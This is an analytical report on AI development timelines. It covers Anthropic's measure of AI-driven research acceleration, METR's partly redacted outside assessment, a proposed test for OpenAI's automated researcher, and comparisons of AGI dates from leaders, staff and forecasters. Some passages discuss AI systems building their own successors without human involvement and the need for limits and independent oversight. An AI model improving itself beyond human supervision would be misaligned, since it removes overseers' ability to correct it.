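The index is a better measure than running time because it estimates how much of the work AI does. But Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit, and the difference between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely somebody was supervising, which may not be clear from a Slack thread. At least 64% of the work sits at AL3, just below the threshold. If the raters wrongly promoted 10% of the tasks that belonged there, about seven points of the 26% would be error. An error of that size couldn't explain the rise from under 1%,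 provided the raters applied the same standard in both months.

Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, and METR had already begun a separate assessment, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

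METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips or for a decision. But a company would get a very different answer about its progress from staff reports than from benchmarks.

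In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had problems with its sample size and framing.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have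 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outside review also has limits when the company controls the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

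### A test for March 2028

OpenAI still has time to publish a test for its automated AI researcher before it has results that could influence the test's design. So far it has said only that the system should handle larger research projects under human supervision.

Outsiders would have to choose the projects, because a company that searches its own records can pick the ones its agents finished. Each project would need a stated size, such as three months of a skilled researcher's time, and an unpublished answer. The projects should also include open questions, where deciding which experiment to run is part of the work. Research groups with unpublished papers could supply the projects, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues.

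The test would also need to limit help from supervisors, who could otherwise supply all the ideas. The organisers might allow one half-hour meeting a week and record everything the supervisor suggests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, recommends that companies record how researchers spend their time. The organisers could use similar records to check whether the system was saving its supervisors work or just changing it. They should also cap spending on each project.

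The pass mark should depend on the number of projects. Suppose OpenAI wanted to show that its system succeeds 80% of the time, and the organisers set 20 projects. If they required 16 successes, a system with an 80% success rate would fail 37% of the time by chance. If they required 14, it would pass 91% of the time, while a system with a 50% success rate would pass only 6% of the time. With two projects, no pass mark could separate the two systems reliably.

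The judges who know a question best are usually people who have already answered it, and they may favour their own method. Independent reviewers could read human and AI reports with the labels removed, but they might miss errthat a specialist would catch. Using both would add little to the cost of a three-month project. If some of the projects were OpenAI's own, the judges would also need to see confidential work, as METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI could reasonably keep the right to redact its methods, provided it agreed before the test not to redact the score.

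## What dates have the other companies given, and how have they moved?

In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive thought powerful AI might be little more than a year away, and in June 2026 he thought it was probably a year or two away. Leaders at Google DeepMind and Baidu have given later dates for AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has called superintelligence "in sight" without naming a year.

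### Anthropic from 2024 to 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described what powerful AI could do for the world if everything went right. Fast Company (2024) reported that he believed it could arrive as early as 2026. Both the magazine and Lockwood, who keeps notes on AI predictions on his personal website, called the system superintelligence. That term somewhat overstates Amodei's claim, since a model can outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields without far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything.

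"As early as 2026" gives an earliest date but no latest date. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, Amodei can still say that 2026 was a real possibility when he wrote.

Anthropic gave a narrower window in March 2025, in response to the White House science office's request for advice on a national AI plan. It wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). It also stated without qualification that someone would build the technology during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. In a summary of the letter on its website, Anthropic replaced "could" with "we expect" and shortened the window to late 2026 or early 2027.

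One forecaster could hold all three views by thinking that the turn of 2027 is the most likely time and that arrival by January 2029 is nearly certain. But an official reading the letter would have seen an early date described as possible, while a visitor to the website would have seen a prediction.

Anthropic also made requests of the government that depended on the date, which gave it a motive to name an early year. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, because it projected that training a single leading model would by then take about five gigawatts. A government would have less reason to rush to approve power lines for a technology that was 15 years away. But in the same letter, Anthropic also asked for federal testing of AI models, including its own, which would do less for its business.

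The early end of the window was doubtful even on Anthropic's assumptions. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires enough chips to run millions of copies of the model, and he later wrote that the largest projected clusters would reach that size in about 2027. A model that was capable enough in late 2026 might therefore not have met the definition until more chips were available.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote again that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. He gave the shorter period a "decent chance" and added that there was a "very strong chance" of powerful AI in the next few years. He also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next without human help. In a footnote he allowed a few more years for many of the effects on society, which is how he could expect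 AI to outperform everyone within two years but take up to five to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put odds on that second event in May 2026. The Decoder reported that he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. If "by 2027" meant by the end of that year, Clark thought it unlikely to happen within the period Amodei had mentioned in January. The two may still agree, since Amodei had written only that it "may" happen then. Unlike Clark's odds, that wording is too vague to score for accuracy.

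A month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", or until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. "Likely" is stronger than "decent chance", but the prediction now had a condition. Again addressing governments, he argued that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. He wanted the government to test the most capable models and block the release of unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft.

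By September Amodei wanted the industry to push the date back. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported his appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before.

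In June, Amodei was still giving a year or two, although the speed-up was well under way and a company that doubles its speed should expect to reach its goal sooner. He may have allowed for the speed-up in January, when he wrote that AI-written code was already accelerating Anthropic's work and would soon do so more. He may also have underestimated how much work remained. "A year or two" is too vague to distinguish between these explanations.

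### The argument from scaling

Amodei's dates rest mainly on scaling laws, which relate the resources that go into training a model to how well it performs. He and his co-founders were among the first to document them. In their usual form, a model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

error ∝ C^(−a)

Here C is the amount of computing and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. A hundred times as much reduces it by 21%. Steady progress therefore requires repeatedly multiplying the amount of computing. When Amodei writes of the laws continuing for another year or two, he is also assuming that companies will keep finding the money, chips and electricity.

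He then has to show that lower error leads to Nobel-level ability. His evidence is that AI's measured skills have improved smoothly for a decade, while commentators kept announcing that progress had stalled or that a breakthrough had arrived. He wrote that three years before the January essay, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By 2026, he said, it was making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the best engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI.

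Amodei concluded from this that, as long as the trend holds, AI will surpass people at "essentially everything" within a few years at most. That conclusion is too strong, because researchers can plot a trend only for skills that somebody has found a way to measure, and those tend to be the ones with clear right answers, such as mathematics and code. Those skills could improve exactly as he expects while judgement about which research to pursue improved more slowly. Amodei replies that models are advancing fairly evenly in all areas, so any remaining unevenness may not matter. His conclusion about "essentially everything" depends mostly on that empirical claim.

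Amodei's powerful AI must be able to work alone for hours, days or weeks. He cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability. A 40-hour working week is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. If task length doubles every four months from January 2026, a model reaches one week in early 2027 and four weeks in the autumn of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, a model reaches one week around the end of 2027 and four weeks in early 2029. Amodei's "1–2 years" therefore follows from the faster trend, and only if succeeding half the time is good enough.

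### Late 2026

The window that Anthropic described to the White House for powerful AI has now opened, and AI has come closest to that description in mathematics. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and this is about as strong an example as there could be, although a person shares the credit.

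The same definition called for extremely good novels. In the same issue, thezvi wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September and that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). But writing code is only part of building a model, and by Anthropic's own index, people were involved in all of its research in August. Amodei said in November that it would not be safe to let Claude develop its successors alone, and that recursive self-improvement might need a limit, though he did not say where to set it.

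Anthropic's system can do some, but not all, of what Amodei described. The deadline for the company's March 2025 expectation is early 2027. The deadline for its claim about the current administration is January 2029, and missing that one would count against Anthropic much more because the company didn't hedge the claim.

### Google DeepMind and Baidu

Google DeepMind has no single date. Shane Legg, one of its founders, has long given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Hassabis, its chief executive, expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, according to Lockwood. The laboratory's safety plan prepares for an earlier date than Hassabis expects.

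Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are closer than they look. Legg's even odds by 2028 leave a 50% chance of a later date, and most of that chance could easily fall in Hassabis's range. "Start to emerge" is also vague. Someone impressed by the Riemann proof could argue that AGI has already started to emerge, while someone who expects a system that can do any office job might not agree until well after 2035.

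Hassabis and Amodei have a more basic disagreement about whether current architectures, the basic designs of today's models, are enough for AGI. Hassabis has questioned whether they are, as Hindustan Times reported. If they aren't, AGI requires at least one invention, and more computing will help only if it helps someone find that invention. It is hard to predict when an invention will come, which is a good reason to give a wide range of dates. Amodei thinks more of what already works will probably be enough, so he can estimate a year by extrapolating from past progress.

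The next two years should help settle this. If computing power keeps growing but models stop improving on long, open-ended work, Hassabis will look right. But if AI systems invent the missing design themselves, both men could claim to have been right.

The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company that also trains AI models, has given the most distant date in this group. According to Lockwood, he said that AGI was "more than 10 years away", which puts it in the mid-2030s at the earliest. His prediction would be wrong only if AGI arrived sooner than that, while almost any outcome would be consistent with Amodei's "as early as 2026".

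### Meta and Microsoft

Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 memo that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". A year later, he said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Because the memo gave no target year for superintelligence that he would have had to change or defend, he could lower his expectations about agents without mentioning superintelligence.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving* on 22 November 2026. According to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), he objected to people who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. His concern was how much power people would hand over to such systems. That concern applies whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty, though the essay's title suggests that Wang expects the shorter timeline.

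Microsoft also has a superintelligence team. Recruits and investors can tell from the name what the team is for, but not what it should have achieved by any particular year.

The table lists the statements that say something about timing.

| Speaker | When | What the date refers to | Date given | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | None |
| Anthropic, letter | March 2025 | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could" |
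| Anthropic, letter | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Before the administration ends in January 2029 | "Will" |
| Anthropic, website | 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | Within 1–2 years | "Decent chance" |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI that builds the next generation alone | 1–2 years away | "May" |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor alone | By 2027; by the end of 2028 | 30%; 60% |
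| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Within a year or two | "Likely" if scaling continues |
| Legg | Held for years | AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| Hassabis | Not given | AGI starting to emerge | 2030–2035 | None |
| Baidu's chief executive | Not given | AGI | More than 10 years away | None |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "Now in sight" | None |

### Measuring how fast a date recedes

A simple ratio shows how far a speaker's date slips as time passes. If someone predicts the year Y₁ at time t₁ and the year Y₂ at a later time t₂, the drift is:

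drift = (Y₂ − Y₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Drift is the number of years a target date moves later for each year that passes. A fixed date has a drift of 0, a date that is always "next year" has a drift of 1, and a date that the speaker brings forward has a negative drift. OpenAI's March 2028 target had a drift of 0 between October 2025 and September 2026, but a company can easily leave a target unchanged until it is nearly due.

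Anthropic's two most comparable statements are what its website said it expected in March 2025 and what Amodei called "likely" in June 2026. The midpoint of the predicted window moved from about the start of 2027 to about the end of 2027. That is a shift of about 12 months over the 15 months between the statements, or a drift of 0.8 months per month.

At that rate, the wait shrinks by only 0.2 years each year. If powerful AI seems 1.5 years away and the expected date keeps drifting at 0.8, it will arrive after 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 years, at the end of 2033. Two statements can't establish a steady rate, so this isn't a forecast. The result also depends heavily on how the windows are read. If the date had moved by 9 months instead of 12, the drift would be 0.6 and the wait a little under four years. If it had moved by 15 months, the drift would be 1 and powerful AI would always be 1.5 years away.

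Amodei's wording probably explains some of the drift. In January 2026 he prefaced "1–2 years away" with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", an essay from October 2024. A date given as "in one to two years" moves forward whenever someone repeats it, even if they haven't reconsidered it.

Herbert Simon's twenty-year prediction of 1960 shows the same effect, because he reprinted it in a book in 1965. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, counts the twenty years from the book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. A reader who mistook the reprint for a new forecast would calculate a drift of exactly 1.

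Low drift doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate, either. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions takes that to mean by 1997. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him. Going by those two statements, his date moved 19 years earlier in three years, a drift of about −6, and both dates were wrong.

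Outside forecasters' dates can drift faster than any company's. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its date for superintelligence from late 2027 to 2034 between April and December 2025. Those dates give a drift of nearly 10 years per calendar year, but the first came from a scenario built around the most likely year, and the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said his own timelines were already longer than 2027 when it came out. The Independent also reports a slip of about three years, which would still put the drift above 4. AI Futures has no model to sell, and Kokotajlo said progress was going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He may have changed his mind because the evidence changed, as a forecaster should.

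A date can also drift when nobody changes their mind. The forecasters at the invented company from earlier gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2035. Suppose they made those forecasts at the start of 2026 and then only ruled out each year that passed without AGI. By the end of 2028 they would have ruled out 30% of the probability. Half of the remaining 70% is 35%, so their new median is the date by which they had originally given a 65% chance of AGI. If the chance is spread evenly between 2031 and 2035, that date is the end of 2033. The median has moved three years in three years, a drift of 1, and the forecasters had originally given a 70% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2028.

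So Anthropic's drift of 0.8 does not show that its forecasts are dishonest or even poor. By the same reasoning, Legg's drift of 0 means he has become more optimistic about the near future. A 50% chance by the end of 2028 works out to about 7% a year with ten years to go, but about 29% a year with two years to go.

Stated probabilities test a forecaster better than changes in the predicted date do. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI within two years, and repeats that forecast each time the two years pass without it. If the odds were accurate, the chance of three misses in a row would be 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a fourth miss would halve it again. This test can't be applied to phrases like "as early as" or "decent chance", but a version of it works on Clark's figures. He puts a 30% chance on an AI building its successor on its own by the end of 2027, and another 30% on it first happening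 in 2028. If 2027 ends without it, and there is no new evidence, he should put the chance for 2028 at 30/70, or 43%. A lower figure would mean that he had become less confident.

### People who plan their own projects

Companies may also name early dates without trying to persuade anyone. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know their earlier ones ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. The usual explanation is that planners picture the steps they intend to take and give too little weight to delays they can't foresee. A common remedy is to look up how long similar projects took before considering the plan.

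This probably applies to dates for a particular system, such as OpenAI's automated researcher. The people who set that date are also doing the work, and Altman has said that the company missed earlier goals badly. It applies less well to forecasts of AGI. Someone finishing a report knows what a finished report looks like and controls most of the work, but Amodei's date for powerful AI depends on rivals, chip factories and scientific results nobody has yet. AGI has also never been built, so there are no past cases to check the date against. Past predictions of AGI are a poor substitute, especially in a collection like The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, which is meant to catalogue failures.

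Kokotajlo later judged that his date was too early. The planning fallacy can't explain that, because it concerns people's own projects, and he was not building the systems he made forecasts about, as the companies are. Unlike a student writing an essay, AI companies may decide to slow down for safety, and the systems they are building may speed up the work. If Claude does make each successor faster to build, a company that based its date on how long its past projects took could set it too late.

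## Do research staff expect the same dates as their leaders?

No large AI company appears to have published a survey that asks its whole research staff when they expect AGI or an automated AI researcher. The direct evidence is one informal poll at OpenAI, several surveys about productivity, and public estimates by individual staff, most of whom have since left. This evidence doesn't show that staff are generally more sceptical than their leaders, and some former researchers expect advanced systems earlier than their old employers do. The gap between people close to the companies and most outside experts is much larger than the gap between staff and leaders.

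### Polls inside the companies

Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Half the lab bet that AGI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by 2035. Individual estimates differed widely, and staff mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond.

The OpenAI poll is therefore weak evidence. An employee who thought AGI "likely" by 2035 could have meant a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and the vote was not limited to researchers. There is also no leader's date to compare it with, since OpenAI gave its first official timeline for AI research more than five years later. An individual estimate from the same year is available for comparison. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2045 and only 10% by 2035, the year by which half of OpenAI thought it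 likely. Irpan, an AI researcher, had previously put the 50% date at 2050, and admitted that the particular years came from a gut feeling.

Conjecture, a much smaller AI company, has published an internal survey about AGI timelines and the risk of human extinction. It is closer to a proper staff survey than OpenAI's vote, but we can infer little from it about staff at the companies whose target dates this report covers. Such surveys are also easy to word badly. Conjecture acknowledges that its extinction questions set no time limit, so employees had to guess whether they concerned this century or all of the future.

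Anthropic has asked its staff how much its models speed up their work, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive. *wunan's shortform* says that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2x in November 2025. The mean was more than 3x because some people reported much larger gains than the rest. In a later survey, for Claude Mythos, the figure was 4x. By October 2026 staff reported about 12x, which The Indian Express says was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

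Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, extrapolated the growth in self-reported speed-ups and arrived at mid-2028 for a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than swap its AI for the best human team in the world. That date is only a few months after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, which would probably be less capable. The staff reports, if accurate, would therefore give some support to the leaders' date.

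The reports are probably inaccurate. The 12x figure comes from informal polls in which staff clicked emoji in Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. In its May review of an earlier survey, METR had also complained that the answer options were too coarse, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

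Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. His numbers fit a rule in which making everyone s times as fast is worth as much as having s² times as many people. By that rule, Anthropic should be willing to keep only one researcher in 49 (about 2%) at 7x, and one in 144 at 12x. Speed is worth more than headcount because some steps of research have to happen in order, and extra people can't shorten them. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject even the 7x trade.

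OpenAI has asked its staff almost exactly this question. Its survey covered 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the median answer was to give up 40% of the team's headcount. The remaining 60% would then do the work of the full team, a gain of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67x. Under the same rule, each researcher's speed-up is the square root of that, about 1.3x.

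The 1.3x and 12x figures are not quite comparable because they use different baselines. As Tadepalli describes the OpenAI question, staff who gave up the newest agents would still have had GPT-5.2, an older model, while Anthropic's polls asked people to compare themselves with having no AI at all. The 1.3x is therefore a gain on top of whatever GPT-5.2 provided. But for the two figures to agree, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers about nine times as fast, and Anthropic's heavy users had reported 2x for a model of about the same age. The gap more likely arises because people give larger multiples when a poll asks for them directly than when they have to say what they would pay.

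Anthropic's leaders have been more cautious than the staff polled on Slack about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded to METR's report in November, wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat. He and the staff described the speedup within weeks of each other. The company's earlier view was closer to that of its employees. A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as saying that it took the 4x survey seriously and found it consistent with its own experience.

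Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would like a third party to survey employees, managers and leaders, using the same questions at every company. It would give most weight to employees who understand exactly what each kind of speed-up means and have thought about forecasting. This would give better estimates, but a survey of only those people would not show what the whole staff believes, because people who think a lot about AI forecasting may expect earlier dates than their colleagues.

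### Named researchers and their leaders

Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left to pursue riskier basic research. In January 2026 he said AGI would likely arrive by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He had once expected it somewhat sooner and thought that scaling up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, would lead directly to AGI. He now believes models must also learn continuously, as people do, and perceive more than text.

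Seven months later, Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, but he and Tworek may have meant different systems. Altman's main test was whether a model could invent new things, which it could do without learning continuously. Some of the gap between 2026 and 2029 is therefore a difference in definition, though Tworek also sounds less confident than Altman. Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher and one of its founders, is even less confident, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

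At Google DeepMind, by contrast, a former research scientist has suggested earlier dates than Hassabis. Alex Turner said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, or between October 2027 and April 2028, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Since a superintelligence would also count as AGI, Turner allows for AGI about two years before Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035 begins. But Turner was describing what could happen and Hassabis what he expected, so they may disagree less than their dates suggest. Turner also thinks that AI abilities are "spiky", with models already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways but still lacking common sense.

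The forecast closest to a company's goal comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 he and his colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's March 2028 deadline for a more modest system. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down. OpenAI no longer assumes this in its target, since it has said that it may choose to wait.

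Kokotajlo's dates have moved a good deal in both directions. At the start of 2026, The Independent reported him as saying "around 2030". In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward his median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would sooner keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and it reflects his judgement of one model more than any new measurement. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before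 2029, and within three months he thought 2027 likely.

Tworek, Karpathy, Turner and Kokotajlo have all left their companies, so they can say things that current employees may not. But they no longer have access to internal results, so their estimates don't show what their former colleagues now believe. The polls of Anthropic staff include no date to compare with Amodei's "year or two". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, wrote in November of delivering safe AGI "in the next few years", but none of the staff estimates above comes from Microsoft.

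A current researcher and a leader at OpenAI discussed the same thing in the same month, though neither gave a date. In the November survey report, a researcher who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, said he was still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure this would last long. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that after OpenAI upgraded to a better base model, solutions to open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. thezvi quotes him as saying that "such a sudden transformation is plausible in deep learning research too". The two appear to expect much the same thing, and both are unsure about it.

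### What outsiders expect

Outside forecasts differ from one another by more than twenty years:

| Who | When they answered | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better than people at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
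| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |

AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers about the future of the field, published its survey in September 2026, but more than 1,000 researchers had answered it in December 2024 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). They had not seen any model released in the following 21 months, so comparing their date of 2042 with one that Altman or Amodei gave in 2026 would mix a difference of opinion with a difference in what people knew.

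The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs panels of experts and of superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Its expert panel gave even odds of AGI by 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. The experts were therefore giving AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their even-odds date without the assumption would be later.

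FRI's definition of AGI is also demanding, because AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on when AI can do so in the hardest one. Suppose that by some year AI has a 90% chance of passing the test in each of 20 occupations. If those chances were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of passing in all 20 (0.9²⁰). In reality the chances rise and fall together, so the figure would be higher, but requiring every occupation still gives a later date than requiring most of them would.

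Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives a rough idea of how much definitions matter. Its questions about two kinds of general AI have similar numbers of forecasters (1,800 and 1,900), but the median dates are more than four years apart. A difference of that size could account for most of the gap between Metaculus's later date and Altman's or Amodei's.

Different definitions can't explain the gap between FRI's and AI Futures' forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. "Virtually all" is slightly looser than FRI's "every", but beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The two systems are therefore roughly equally difficult to achieve, yet AI Futures gives even odds of reaching its version by around the end of 2027, while FRI's experts don't give even odds until after 2050. AI Futures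 had six more months of evidence, but that evidence changed its own forecasts by only a year or two.

The disagreement is over what happens once AI can do AI research. AI Futures' model treats AI that dominates every expert as one more research milestone, which superhuman AI researchers would reach quickly. People who expect later dates usually think progress will then have to wait for something outside the laboratory, such as data about work in other fields. Tadepalli, who makes this point, adds that METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence on whether progress will have to wait. The report was the biggest reason AI Futures changed its mind, but it measured only how fast the company was improving its models. People who thought superhuman AI research would take decades to produce superhuman lawyers have no reason to change their minds after reading it.

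People looking at the same evidence disagree even about when a superhuman AI researcher will exist. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but, unless developers slow down, would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Why the dates differ

One explanation is that leaders name early dates to attract money. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, argued in November 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic want people to believe AGI is imminent so that they can raise "astoundingly large amounts of money". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he also welcomed Kokotajlo's move towards later dates, which Kokotajlo has since reversed.

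Todd's review of recent predictions offers some support for Marcus. Of the groups he compared, company leaders were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. For longer forecasts, it matters whether the correction is to add up to a year or to multiply the wait by up to three. When OpenAI set its March 2028 target in October 2025, the date was 29 months away. Adding a year would make it March 2029, while tripling the wait would make it January 2033. Todd reviewed short-term predictions, so we can't tell from his results which correction to use.

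Commercial incentives also do not explain some of the earliest dates. Kokotajlo and Turner have no model to sell, yet both expect advanced systems sooner than Hassabis, who has one to sell. They may have a different motive, since both are trying to warn people, but that would not help explain why leaders and outside experts disagree.

Leaders might instead know something that outsiders don't. If so, outsiders should move towards the leaders' dates when a company shows them its data, which is roughly what happened when Anthropic showed METR its data. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had modelled the question, expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR then estimated 1.9x, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI, which implies a speed-up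 of roughly 1.7x from AI (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). Under AI Futures' most aggressive model, the chance of one that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. Outsiders had missed the acceleration partly because it shows up clearly only when unreleased models are included.

But not all inside information favours early dates. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from internal use at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

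Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but not in the computing used for experiments, which a company would naturally increase if AI made its researchers more productive. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli estimates that doubling the growth of experimental computing would speed up progress by 1.24x even if AI helped no more than before. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this.

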